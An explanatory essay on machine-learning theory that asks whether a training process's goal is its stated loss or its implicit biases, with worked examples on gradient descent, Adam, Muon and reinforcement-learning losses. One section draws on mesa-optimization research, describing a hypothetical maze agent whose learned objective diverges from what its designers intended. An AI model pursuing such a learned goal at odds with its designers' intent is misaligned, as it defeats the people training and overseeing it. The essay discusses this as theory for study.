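# Stated Losses and Implicit Biases: Which, if Either, Is the Goal of a Training Process?

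## The question: what is a training process trying to do?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training finds useful values for them. A programmer writes a function that measures how wrong the network's answers are, and a computer changes the parameters a little at a time, often over many thousands of rounds, to reduce that measure. People in the field describe this procedure in terms of purpose, saying that training minimises the error, looks for a solution or tries to fit the data.

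But the measure of error doesn't by itself determine where training ends. A large network can usually fit its training data perfectly in a vast number of ways, and the procedure is far more likely to end at some of them than at others, for reasons that aren't written in the code. So if the procedure is trying to do something, it might be trying to reduce the error the programmer defined, or to reach the kind of solution it tends to reach. It might also not be trying to do anything.

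### One training step

PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, a beginners' tutorial for a widely used software library, trains a small network to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. Without the bookkeeping, its training loop comes to five lines:

```
predictions = network(pictures, parameters)           # predict
loss = loss_function(predictions, labels)             # score
gradient = slopes(loss, parameters)                   # differentiate
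parameters = parameters - learning_rate * gradient    # update
go back to the first line with the next batch         # repeat
```

The second line contains the *stated loss*, the loss function that the programmer wrote into the training code and whose gradient the code uses to change the parameters. The tutorial uses cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The *loss value* is the number this function returns for one batch of data, here 64 pictures. The tutorial's first loss value is 2.298, close to the 2.303 that a network would get by giving all ten classes the same probability.

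The third line computes the *gradient*, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter, or about 670,000 entries for this small network. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly and the others stayed fixed. A batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over the whole training set. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a textbook chapter, shows that this estimate is right on average when the examples are chosen at random, though a single step can still go the wrong way.

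The fourth line is the *update rule*, the code that turns gradients into parameter changes. The rule shown is gradient descent, which multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate (0.001 in the tutorial), and subtracts the result from the parameter. Other rules use the same gradient differently. Fleuret's lecture *Stochastic gradient descent* gives the formula for Adam, a common default. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the slope and of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Muon, a more recent rule, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and makes the update equally strong in all the directions in which that matrix changes.

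The *training process* consists of the data, the stated loss, the update rule, the starting values of the parameters, and settings such as the learning rate and batch size, all running together. In the tutorial, one pass through the 60,000 training pictures takes 938 updates. The network correctly classified 43.1% of a separate set of test pictures after the first pass and 70.3% after the tenth.

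### Many perfect fits, few destinations

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a problem small enough to work by hand. The model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and one training example, for which it predicts *a* + 2*b* and the correct answer is 1. Infinitely many pairs (*a*, *b*) fit the example perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 0.5), (−1, 1) and (0.2, 0.4), and they all lie on the line *a* + 2*b* = 1. If the stated loss is half the squared error, it is zero everywhere on that line.

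Gradient descent starts from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1. The first prediction is 0, which is too low by 1, so the loss is 0.5 and the slopes for *a* and *b* are −1 and −2. The first update moves the parameters to (0.1, 0.2), and the next two move them to (0.15, 0.3) and (0.175, 0.35). The error halves each time, and the parameters converge to (0.2, 0.4). Repeating the run gives the same result. The slope for *b* is always twice the slope for *a*, so the parameters move along a straight line from (0, 0), which meets the line of perfect fits only at (0.2, 0.4).

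That point is also the perfect fit closest to (0, 0), the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters, although nothing in the code refers to the size of the parameters. Zhao proves the general version for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On a linear problem with more unknowns than equations, if a run starts from zero and reaches a perfect fit, that fit is the one closest to zero.

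Changing other parts of the process, while keeping the example and the way of scoring *a* and *b*, changes the destination:

| Procedure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Gradient descent | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| Adam, with a shrinking learning rate | (0, 0) | about (0.33, 0.33) |
| Gradient descent on the square roots of *a* and *b* | both just above 0 | near (0, 0.5) |

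The second run ends at the perfect fit nearest to its own starting point. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives this as the general result for linear regression. Adam divides each slope by a measure of that slope's recent size. Here one slope is always double the other, so the division cancels the difference and both parameters move in equal steps. In the last row, the code adjusts two numbers *p* and *q* and sets *a* = *p*² and *b* = *q*². Values close to zero then grow slowly. Because *b* grows faster than *a*, it accounts for nearly all of the fit, and *a* stays almost at zero.

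A training process has an *implicit bias* when it systematically favours some solutions over others and no term of the stated loss expresses that preference. "Preference" is a figure of speech at this stage. Zhao writes that the algorithm behaves as if it preferred some solutions, and Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, call the bias "a by-product rather than an explicitly enforced property". An *explicit regularizer*, by contrast, is a penalty (on large parameters, for instance) that the programmer writes into the loss and the code differentiates along with the rest of it.

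Interest in these biases comes from a puzzle about real networks, which often have far more parameters than training examples. Many parameter settings then do well on the training data, and most of those do badly on new data. Yet Vardi reports that training tends to find settings that do well on both, even without an explicit regularizer. Researchers widely believe that implicit bias is a large part of the reason. But the proofs mostly concern simplified networks, and Vardi described the bias of some practical architectures as poorly understood. A bias also doesn't always help. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), an influential early paper on the problem, found that having the smallest parameters did not predict how well a fit would do on new data.

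*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows the same thing as the table, but on a larger problem. The task was to recover a 40-by-40 matrix with a simple structure (rank 3) from too few measurements to determine it, so infinitely many matrices fitted the data. Nine update rules each reduced the loss on the measurements almost to zero, with no explicit regularizer. At their best learning rates, gradient descent, Muon and two other rules had a relative error of at most 0.313 in recovering the matrix in every run, while Adam and the other four had errors of at least 0.337. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across a hundredfold range of learning rates. Muon recovered the matrix poorly at the highest learning rate at which it still fitted the data, so the outcome depends on the settings as well as on the rule.

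### Whose goal?

Discussions of training easily shift between attributing its goal to one person or thing and another. PyTorch's tutorial describes "the loss function that we want to minimize during training", which attributes the goal to the programmers. Its opening lines describe the model as what "optimizes" the parameters, though the model is what the procedure changes.

The designers have goals in the ordinary sense. They want a network that classifies new pictures correctly, and they use the stated loss to get one. The tutorial's code measures accuracy on the test pictures, but with differentiation switched off, so the result never changes the network's parameters.

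The trained model may or may not have goals of its own, and any it has may differ from what training rewards. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns to run mazes. Training gives it a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise (a reward is a score that training pushes up, while a loss is one that it pushes down). Every door in the training mazes happens to be red. In a new maze, the agent might go for doors, or it might go for red objects and ignore a blue door, because both habits earn full reward in training. The designers may have wanted something else, such as a robot that can find its way out of a building.

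The process that changes an agent's parameters is distinct from both the designers and the trained agent. From here on, the *goal of the process* means whatever the process itself is directed at, if anything. Hubinger and colleagues use separate terms for the three goals: the programmers' intended goal, the "base objective" of the training process, and the "mesa-objective" of a trained model that carries out its own search. Most of the argument in AI safety has been about the mesa-objective. The base objective has usually seemed too obvious to need discussion, since one can read it in the training code.

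Some researchers take seriously the idea that a training process could have goals. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes a formal test on which a system is an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when the consequences of its actions changed. By that test, the process of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, counts as an agent, but the trained network generally does not, because its parameters are frozen and it no longer adapts.

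### The puzzle

The stated loss is the obvious candidate for the goal of the process, because it is written in the code, the computer evaluates it, and every update is computed from its gradient. An implicit bias isn't written anywhere in the program, so somebody has to work it out. They can do this with a proof like Zhao's or with techniques such as backward error analysis, which finds a modified loss whose smooth descent matches the actual steps more closely than that of the stated loss.

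But the stated loss doesn't explain why training ends at (0.2, 0.4) instead of (1, 0), because the loss and its gradient are zero everywhere on the line of perfect fits. Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective as whatever criterion the training process uses to select between possible systems, and elsewhere in the paper they equate it with the specified loss function. These descriptions don't match in the two-parameter problem, because something besides the loss selected among the fits.

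We can also get almost the same result by writing the preference into the loss. If we add a small penalty, 0.025 times the sum of the squared parameters, the new loss has its minimum at about (0.198, 0.396). Zhao shows that as such a penalty approaches zero, the minimum moves to exactly the point that plain gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. A programmer who adds the penalty and one who doesn't therefore end up with almost the same parameters, though only the first asked for small ones. Does the first programmer's training process have a goal that the second's lacks?

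People often say that natural selection favours fitness, which is roughly expected reproductive success. Hubinger and colleagues treat fitness as evolution's objective, though they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Yet nothing in nature computes an organism's fitness and adjusts its genes accordingly. Some genes become more common as organisms live, reproduce and die. If a process can only have a goal that it computes, natural selection has no goal. But if computing the goal is not required, an implicit bias is not ruled out as a goal just because it appears nowhere in the training code.

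There are three main positions. The first is that the stated loss is the goal because the process contains code that explicitly represents the quantity to be reduced, and uses it as such. Hubinger and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition of an optimizer. The second is that the goal is whatever function best describes where training goes, whether or not anyone wrote it down, so the implicit biases could be part of the goal along with the loss. The third is that the process has no goal, and that the loss and the biases are features of a mechanism that changes parameters. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, comes close to this position by describing reward and loss signals as reshaping a network rather than expressing what is good, although the essay is mostly about what trained agents come to value.

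## What the training code computes, and what actually moves the parameters

The computer produces a loss value for each batch, but the update uses a gradient that comes from a separate calculation. In ordinary training, the parameters would move in exactly the same way if the computer never produced the loss value. The usual argument for treating the stated loss as the goal starts by combining two separate claims, that the computer literally computes the loss and that this computation drives the updates.

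### One picture, three classes

Suppose a network assigns a picture probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, and the second class is correct. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, so the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.609.

The network computes one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 1.946, 0.693 and 0 become 7, 2 and 1, and then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Course notes from the University of Toronto show that the slope of the loss with respect to each score is that class's probability minus its target, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second class is correct here, so the gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1).

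Subtracting a tenth of this from the scores would raise the correct class's probability from 0.2 to 0.224 and lower the loss to 1.497. Training can change only the network's parameters, so the code uses the slopes on the scores to calculate slopes for the parameters. For a weight in the last layer, it multiplies the slope on the score the weight feeds by the input to that weight. If the input is 2 and the weight feeds the second score, the weight's slope is −1.6.

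The number 1.609 plays no part in any of this, and it doesn't contain enough information to do so:

| Probabilities (second class correct) | Loss function | Loss value | Gradient on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | cross-entropy | 1.609 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | cross-entropy | 1.609 | (0.1, −0.8, 0.7) |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | cross-entropy plus 5 | 6.609 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) |

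Swapping the two wrong classes changes the update but not the loss value, whereas adding 5 to the loss changes only its value.

The loss value and its gradient tend to shrink together because the code computes both from the same probabilities. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the loss and every component of its gradient approach 0. A falling loss is therefore a useful sign to someone monitoring the run, even though the parameter update doesn't use the loss value.

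### How the code finds slopes without the value

Software libraries find gradients by automatic differentiation. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the library records every operation in a graph while the program runs, then traces the graph from the result back to the inputs, applying the chain rule at each operation.

Red Hat (2026) gives a small example, *y* = *x*² + 3*x* + 1 at *x* = 2. The forward pass gives *y* = 11. The backward pass starts from the slope of *y* with respect to itself, which is 1 whatever the value of *y*. Addition passes this 1 unchanged to each term. The *x*² term multiplies it by 2*x*, which is 4, and the 3*x* term multiplies it by 3, so the slope of *y* with respect to *x* is 7. The constant contributes nothing to the slope, so changing it from 1 to 6 would raise *y* to 16 but leave the slope at 7.

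The backward pass needs some numbers from the forward pass. For instance, PyTorch saves *x* when it computes *x*² because the slope depends on *x*. But the backward pass doesn't normally need the value of the loss. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd*, the backward pass for a single-number loss starts by creating a 1 in the same format as the loss.

Exceptions occur when the last operation in the loss has a slope that depends on its own output. For example, someone could train on perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the cross-entropy. In the three-class example, the perplexity is 5, so the gradient is 5 times the cross-entropy gradient, or (3.5, −4, 0.5).

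A programmer can also leave the loss out altogether. PyTorch's *torch.autograd.backward* documents an option for supplying the starting slopes by hand, so for a single picture these two pieces of code do the same thing to the parameters:

```
# the usual way
loss = cross_entropy(scores, correct_class)
loss.backward()

# the same gradient, with no loss evaluated
scores.backward(probabilities - target)
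```

The second program trains the same network without ever evaluating the cross-entropy. Its code still reflects that function, because someone had to differentiate it to know that "probabilities minus target" was the right gradient to supply. But if a process can only have a goal that it evaluates, the two programs have different goals even though they make identical updates. This seems a strong reason not to require that a goal be computed.

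After the backward pass, the update rule changes the parameters, and most update rules have no access to the loss either. Gradient descent and Adam use only the gradients, and so does momentum, a common variant in Fleuret's lecture that adds a fraction of the previous step. Most PyTorch optimizers can take a step once the gradients have been computed, according to the library's optimizer documentation.

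With Adam, even the scale of the loss hardly affects the updates. If we multiply the loss by 10, every slope grows tenfold, but so does Adam's divisor, which measures the size of recent slopes. The factor of 10 cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

### Where the number does act

Some methods use the loss value to choose the next parameters. In a line search, the code picks a direction, tries steps of different lengths, and keeps one that lowers the loss by enough. In the two-parameter problem, where the model predicts *a* + 2*b* and the answer is 1, the loss at (0, 0) is 0.5. A full step of 1 along the downhill direction leads to (1, 2) and a loss of 8, so the code rejects it. Half a step gives 1.125, which is also too high. A quarter of a step gives 0.031, and the code accepts it. Adding 5 to every loss would not change the result, because the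 search compares losses with one another.

L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss from past gradients, can work this way. PyTorch's implementation requires a function that recomputes the loss on demand, but leaves the line search off by default. Methods like L-BFGS are uncommon in deep learning. Fleuret explains that methods using second-order information, such as curvature, complete fewer iterations with the same amount of computation and can end up with a worse result.

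A more common use of the number is to adjust the learning rate. The rule in R Documentation's *Reduce learning rate on plateau* cuts the learning rate, by default to a tenth, when some measure of performance hasn't improved for a set number of passes through the data. Adding 5 to the loss can trigger a cut that would otherwise not have happened, because by default only a relative improvement of at least 0.01% counts. A fall from 0.0100 to 0.0099 easily meets that threshold, but a fall from 5.0100 to 5.0099 does not.

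Early stopping uses the loss value to determine when to end a run or which saved copy of the network to keep. In large runs, engineers sometimes go back to a saved copy after the loss jumps and skip the batches that came just before the jump. Either decision can change the final network.

But the number in these cases is often computed on separate validation data rather than the training data. The example in PyTorch's documentation of the plateau rule passes it `val_loss`, the validation loss, and early stopping normally uses validation data too. The code never differentiates the validation loss to change the parameters. So if a quantity counts as the goal because the code reads its value and acts on it, the validation loss is a better candidate than the training loss.

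In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy assigns probabilities to actions, and the training code pushes up the probability of each action taken in proportion to the numerical reward that followed. Suppose a policy chooses between A and B with equal probability, and A earns 1 while B earns 0. Choosing A pushes A's score up by 0.5 (the reward times a slope of 0.5), and choosing B does nothing, so the average push is 0.25. If 5 is added to both rewards, choosing A pushes A's score up by 3 and choosing B pushes it down by 2.5. The average is still 0.25, but a single update can now be large and in the wrong direction.

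OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, proves that programmers can subtract any baseline that depends only on the agent's situation without changing the average gradient. A good baseline makes the individual estimates less noisy. Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies rely on scores even more directly, since they don't need a gradient of the score.

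### Losses that exist only for their gradients

The reward has a causal role in that example, but the "loss" in the code for such an algorithm does not measure anything of interest. OpenAI's version multiplies the logarithm of the probability of each action by the total reward of the episode, averages the results and negates the average. The programmer chose this expression because, for data that the current policy has just generated, its gradient is the right one for raising expected reward. The value of the expression doesn't approximate expected reward, even on average.

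After one step, the expression is no longer connected to performance. If a programmer kept minimising it on the same batch, the loss could fall without limit, for example by making an action with a negative return less and less probable. OpenAI warns that performance usually collapses when this happens, and says, "The loss function means nothing." The line labelled `loss` therefore isn't the goal of the process. Expected reward is a much better candidate, though the code never writes it as a differentiable function of the parameters.

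In temporal-difference learning, the code changes the gradient without changing the loss value. This method trains a function to predict how much reward will follow from a situation. After each move, it shifts the prediction for the earlier situation towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the prediction for the new situation. In an example from *Higher-order derivatives*, a page in the documentation for the software library JAX, the earlier prediction is −0.1 and the target is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the error is 1.2.

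The target also depends on the parameters, so differentiating half the squared error as a loss would give an update that partly moves the target towards the prediction. To avoid this, the programmer wraps the target in `stop_gradient`, which returns its input unchanged but sets the slope to zero. (JAX's reference page shows the slope of *x*² at 3 going from 6 to 0.) With the example's three parameters, the update is (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2) without the operation and (1.2, 2.4, −1.2) with it. The loss value is the same in both versions, but the first parameter moves in opposite directions.

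JAX's documentation describes the correct update as "not the gradient of any loss function", and we can check this. If the update were the gradient of a smooth function, its first entry would change with the second parameter at the same rate as its second entry changes with the first parameter. In this example, these rates are −1 and 2, so no function has this update as its gradient. At any single step, we can describe the update as reducing the squared distance to a fixed target, but the target has moved by the next step, and no single function covers the whole run.

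Programmers also replace true slopes with ones they choose. Rounding 3.2 gives 3, and a small change in the input still gives 3, so the true slope is 0 and training gets no information from it. The "straight-through" trick in JAX's documentation keeps the rounding in the forward pass but uses a slope of 1 in the backward pass.

Clipping can act on the gradient or on the loss. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. The gradient (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) has length 1.068, so a limit of 1 reduces it to about (0.66, −0.75, 0.09). Because this shrinks the gradients from some batches and not others, the average update may not follow the gradient of the average loss. PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, builds clipping into its loss. At a common setting, once a successful action has become 20% more probable than it was when the policy generated the data, the loss goes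 flat and that action has no further effect on the parameters. The programmer made the loss flat there to limit the size of the change, not because all policies beyond that point are equally good.

### Which loss: the batch, the dataset or the distribution?

Even for an ordinary classifier, "the loss" can refer to several things. Turner, who also argues that reward is not a target, separates the physical loss, which is the series of loss computations a machine carries out during a training run, from the mathematical loss, an idealised function that people can prove theorems about. Turner distinguishes both from two looser uses of the word. People sometimes say that a loss "represents" what its designers want, which Turner would stop saying, or speak of an agent that cares about achieving a low loss.

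The computer literally computes the physical loss, but only at the parameter settings and on the batches that the run goes through. When people say that training minimises the loss, they normally mean a mathematical loss, and often one that no step of the run evaluates.

A simple example is a model with a single parameter *w* and two training examples, one fit perfectly by *w* = 0 and the other by *w* = 1. The loss on each example is half the squared distance between *w* and the value that fits it. If each batch holds one randomly chosen example, every update moves *w* toward either 0 or 1. But if the learning rate is 1 for the first step, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, *w* after each step is the average of the values that fit the examples drawn so far, and it converges to 0.5. This value minimizes the loss over the whole dataset, even though the code only computes the loss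 on one example at a time.

So if the goal is strictly what the process computes, this process has a goal that keeps switching between 0 and 1. To say that it aims at 0.5, we have to treat each batch loss as an estimate of the dataset loss. That is a natural reading, but it already relies on where the process tends to go. We could also treat the dataset loss as an estimate. Fleuret describes the gradient over the whole dataset as an estimate of the hidden gradient over the distribution that the data came from, which includes all the pictures that nobody collected.

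Alignment researchers have disagreed about the base objective, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of a text. The objective could be to predict the next word of any text, of typical internet text from 2019, or of text drawn from the training dataset with the weights that OpenAI gave to each part. It could also be limited to the passages that GPT-3 saw during training, since it did not see all of the dataset.

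The narrower answers fit the physical process better. The objection is that they leave the base objective undefined for any prompt outside the training data. The maze agent might go for red objects instead of doors in a new maze, but under these answers such a failure would be impossible by definition.

One reply accepted the dataset answer and denied that there was a problem. On this view, there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received on text outside the dataset, only about what signal it would have received if OpenAI had included that text. The reply suggested asking instead what kind of model the designers wanted and why they expected this training to produce it.

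The reply seems right about the physical loss, but it understates what the counterfactual establishes. The cross-entropy formula applies to any text for which we know the next word, so the code determines a loss for new text, but not how much each new text should count. The programmer's choice of loss function therefore fixes only part of what people mean by the base objective, and the rest has to come from the data or an observer's choice of distribution.

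### The shape of the function

Changing the loss function has a large effect on training, although changing the loss value usually has none. Suppose the programmer replaces cross-entropy in the three-class example with the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and their targets. Both functions are lowest when the network is certain of the correct class. But at probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gradient with respect to the scores is now (0.504, −0.456, −0.048) instead of (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The update therefore slightly raises the score of the third class, which cross-entropy would have lowered. The third class is incorrect, but raising its score takes probability away from the first class, where the error is larger.

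A weaker version of the original premise still holds. In ordinary gradient-based training, the gradient that the code computes from the loss function shapes every update, while the loss value usually affects none of them. This computed gradient can differ from the function's actual gradient, because operations like `stop_gradient` change what the code computes for the gradient without changing the loss value.

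This is still a substantial role for the stated loss, but the training loop doesn't check how well it is doing and adjust. If we run gradient descent on the two-parameter problem with a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, each step overshoots by more than the last. The loss goes from 0.5 to 1.125, then to about 2.5 and 5.7, and keeps growing. The loop continues to subtract the gradient because no line in it compares the new loss with the old one.

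## How an implicit bias is found, and how well it predicts

Gradient descent measures the slopes once at the start of each step and follows them for the whole step, while smooth descent, or gradient flow, remeasures them continuously as it moves. Their paths separate slightly at every step, and we can write the gap as a hidden penalty.

The method for this, backward error analysis, comes from the study of numerical solutions to differential equations. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) applied it to gradient descent, and later papers extended it to other update rules.

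### The modified loss, step by step

Suppose the loss depends on one parameter and has slope *g* and curvature *c*, the rate at which the slope changes as the parameter moves. One step of gradient descent with learning rate *h* moves the parameter by −*hg*.

Smooth descent starts with velocity −*g*. The slope changes at a rate of *c* times the velocity, so the velocity, which is minus the slope, starts changing at a rate of *cg*. As for a falling object, the distance covered in a time *h* is the starting velocity times the time, plus half the acceleration times the time squared. That gives −*hg* + (*h*²/2)*cg*, plus terms in *h*³ and higher powers, which are tiny when *h* is small. In a bowl-shaped loss, smooth descent falls short of the real step by about (*h*²/2)*cg*, because the slope gets shallower on the way down.

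To close the gap, we can add a small correction *hk* to the velocity and solve for *k*:

```
one real step:                          -h·g
smooth descent, velocity -g:            -h·g + (h²/2)·c·g
smooth descent, velocity -g + h·k:      -h·g + (h²/2)·c·g + h²·k
these match the real step if:           k = -c·g/2
```

The slope of *g*² is 2*cg*, so *k* is minus a quarter of the slope of *g*². The corrected velocity is therefore the downhill slope of a new function, *L* + (*h*/4)*g*², where *L* is the stated loss. The same argument works with many parameters, and *g*² becomes the sum of all the squared slopes, written ‖∇*L*‖²:

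```
modified loss = L + (h/4)·‖∇L‖²
```

The second term is the implicit regularizer. Gradient descent acts roughly as if it were penalising steep regions of the loss, more strongly at higher learning rates. Barrett and Dherin prove that the modified loss reduces the mismatch after one step from order *h*² to order *h*³.

We can check this on *L* = *x*²/2, whose slope is *x*. With a learning rate of 0.1, a real step multiplies *x* by 0.9, while smooth descent of *L* for the same time multiplies it by 0.9048. The modified loss is 0.525*x*², and smooth descent on it gives 0.9003, so the error is about 15 times smaller. Larger learning rates show where the approximation fails:

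| Learning rate | Real step multiplies *x* by | Smooth descent of *L* | Smooth descent of the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9048 | 0.9003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6065 | 0.5353 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.2231 | 0.0724 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.0821 | 0.0036 |

At a step size of 1.5, the real step jumps over the minimum, which smooth descent on a function of one parameter cannot do. At 2.5, the real run diverges, while the modified loss predicts very fast convergence. Adding more terms to the expansion helps only when the step size *h* is below 1, because the full series for this loss multiplies *L* by 1 + *h*/2 + *h*²/3 + *h*³/4 + …, which has a finite sum only in that range.

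Barrett and Dherin give a formula for the range of learning rates in which the modified loss is a good approximation, but say that the exact limit is difficult to calculate in general. They argue from their experiments that the range overlaps substantially with the learning rates people use.

### When the penalty changes the destination

In the example above, the stated loss and the modified loss both have their minimum at 0, so the penalty affects only the speed. Barrett and Dherin show more generally that a perfect fit to the data is still a minimum of the modified loss, because the penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero. The penalty can change the result only by bending the path towards a different perfect fit.

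They illustrate this with a model that multiplies its two parameters. If the prediction is *ab* and the correct answer is 1, the perfect fits lie along the curve *ab* = 1. Starting from (2, 0), the runs end at these points:

| Procedure | End | *a*² + *b*² |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth descent | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.2 | (2.02, 0.50) | 4.32 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.4 | (1.83, 0.55) | 3.65 |

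Smooth descent keeps *a*² − *b*² fixed at 4. A real step of size *h* multiplies that difference by 1 − *h*²*r*², where *r* is the current error in the prediction, so bigger steps lead to more balanced and smaller parameters. The modified loss for this model is the stated loss times 1 + (*h*/2)(*a*² + *b*²), which also favours small parameters.

But the modified loss underestimates the effect, and is least accurate when the effect is largest. At a learning rate of 0.2, *a*² + *b*² actually falls from 4.47 to 4.32, but smooth descent on the modified loss ends at 4.41, about two-fifths of the way. At 0.02, the shift is much smaller, and the modified loss predicts about nine-tenths of it.

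Barrett and Dherin also trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that networks trained with larger learning rates had smaller squared slopes and better test accuracy. A larger learning rate also makes training faster, so they compared the networks when each had its best test accuracy.

### Batches, momentum and Adam

Training on batches adds a second penalty. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, fixed a set of batches and averaged the result of one pass across all possible orders of the batches. This average follows smooth descent on the stated loss plus both penalties. The second penalty is *h*/4 times the average squared distance between a batch's gradient and the gradient over the whole dataset. It favours parameters at which the batches have similar gradients, and the minima of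 the new loss can differ from those of the stated loss.

The second penalty has no effect if the batches' slopes differ by the same amount everywhere. In the earlier one-parameter problem, where one example's loss was lowest at *w* = 0 and the other's at *w* = 1, each batch's slope differs from the average by 0.5 at every *w*, so the penalty is constant.

The proof assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches in a pass is small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". Even in the beginner's clothing tutorial, that product is 0.001 × 938, or about 0.94, so the terms the proof drops could be large.

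Momentum adds another bias because each update also uses gradients from earlier parameter settings. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, replace an update rule that has memory with one that uses only the current parameters, plus a correction. For gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, the correction includes a penalty of 45 times the learning rate times ‖∇*L*‖². This momentum also makes the steps about ten times longer, but the step-size penalty at that length is only 2.5 times the learning rate times ‖∇*L*‖², so most of the bias towards gentle slopes comes from the memory.

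With Adam, the sign of the effect can flip. Adam keeps running averages of the slopes and of their squares, with default memory settings of 0.9 and 0.999. Without batch noise, it acts as if it were rescaling the gradient of a modified loss, whose extra term is the sum of the absolute slopes multiplied by the learning rate and a coefficient. With the default settings, the coefficient is 0.9/0.1 − 0.999/0.001 = 9 − 999 = −990. Because it is negative, the extra term rewards large slopes, and Adam tends towards sharper places, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss more. If both settings are 0.9, the coefficient is zero.

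Batch noise has the opposite effect, but its effect on each parameter depends on how noisy that parameter's slope is, so the corrections no longer come from one penalty. Cattaneo and Shigida get a single coefficient by replacing these noise levels with one average and ignoring several smaller terms. They then predict that raising the second memory setting favours sharper places when batches are large and flatter ones when batches are small. The switch should happen at roughly twice the batch size at which noise and signal are equally strong.

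Their experiments agree with the predicted direction. When they trained a small language model until it overfitted, a higher setting mostly worked better with small batches, and the trend reversed as the batches grew. They saw the same reversal in sharpness when they trained a 280-million-parameter model on about 25 billion tokens. They describe the predictions as directional, which seems right given how much the derivation leaves out.

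### A bias that small steps don't remove

None of this explains why training on a linear problem ends at one perfect fit instead of another. If the correct answer in the first section's two-parameter problem is 5 instead of 1, the stated loss is (*a* + 2*b* − 5)²/2. The sum of the squared slopes is exactly ten times the loss, so the modified loss is (1 + 2.5*h*) times the stated loss. The two losses therefore have the same downhill direction at every point, and the penalty doesn't change where training ends.

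As before, the destination depends on the starting point and the update rule, and gradient descent moves along the direction (1, 2). Sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam, ignores the size of each slope and moves every parameter by the same amount, so it travels along (1, 1). Coordinate descent changes only the parameter with the steepest slope, which is always *b*. With small enough steps, they end here:

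| Update rule | From (0, 0) | From (3, 0) | What is smallest, starting from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | (3.4, 0.8) | Euclidean norm (ordinary length) |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | (3.67, 0.67) | largest entry |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | (3, 1) | sum of the absolute entries |

A norm measures the overall size of a list or matrix of numbers. Each rule in the table finds the smallest perfect fit by a different norm. Each rule also lowers the loss fastest for a given step length, if we measure that length by the norm in the last column. Finding the smallest fit depends on starting at zero, though, since gradient descent from (3, 0) ends far from it.

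Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove the sign descent result for any problem with a single input vector, as long as the run starts from zero and the step sizes shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. They prove a matching result for an idealised Muon, which finds a fit with the smallest spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector). In our example, Muon ends at (1, 2), like gradient descent.

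The formula they give for Muon's endpoint also gives the endpoint of gradient descent on every problem of this kind. That point is the smallest fit by both the Euclidean and the spectral norm, so we need a different problem to determine which of the two the process was "really" minimising.

These biases may also show up in large models. Qu and colleagues trained two language models with 561 million parameters, one with Muon and one with Adam, and then fine-tuned each with both rules. Each model did better with the rule that had originally trained it. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell to 71.6% of its starting value when the Muon-trained model was fine-tuned with Muon, and to 73.9% with Adam. For the Adam-trained model, the figures were 71.0% with Adam and 71.9% with Muon. The Muon-trained weights also had a visibly different structure. Qu and colleagues attribute the worse results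 from switching rules to the two biases, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

### Margins: what Adam and Muon favour in classification

Classifiers need a different description because their loss usually has no minimum. Suppose a classifier scores one training example as *a* + 2*b*, and a higher score means more confidence in the correct class. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the score rises but never reaches zero, so *a* and *b* can grow forever, but their ratio settles down. Gradient descent approaches the direction (1, 2), and sign descent approaches (1, 1).

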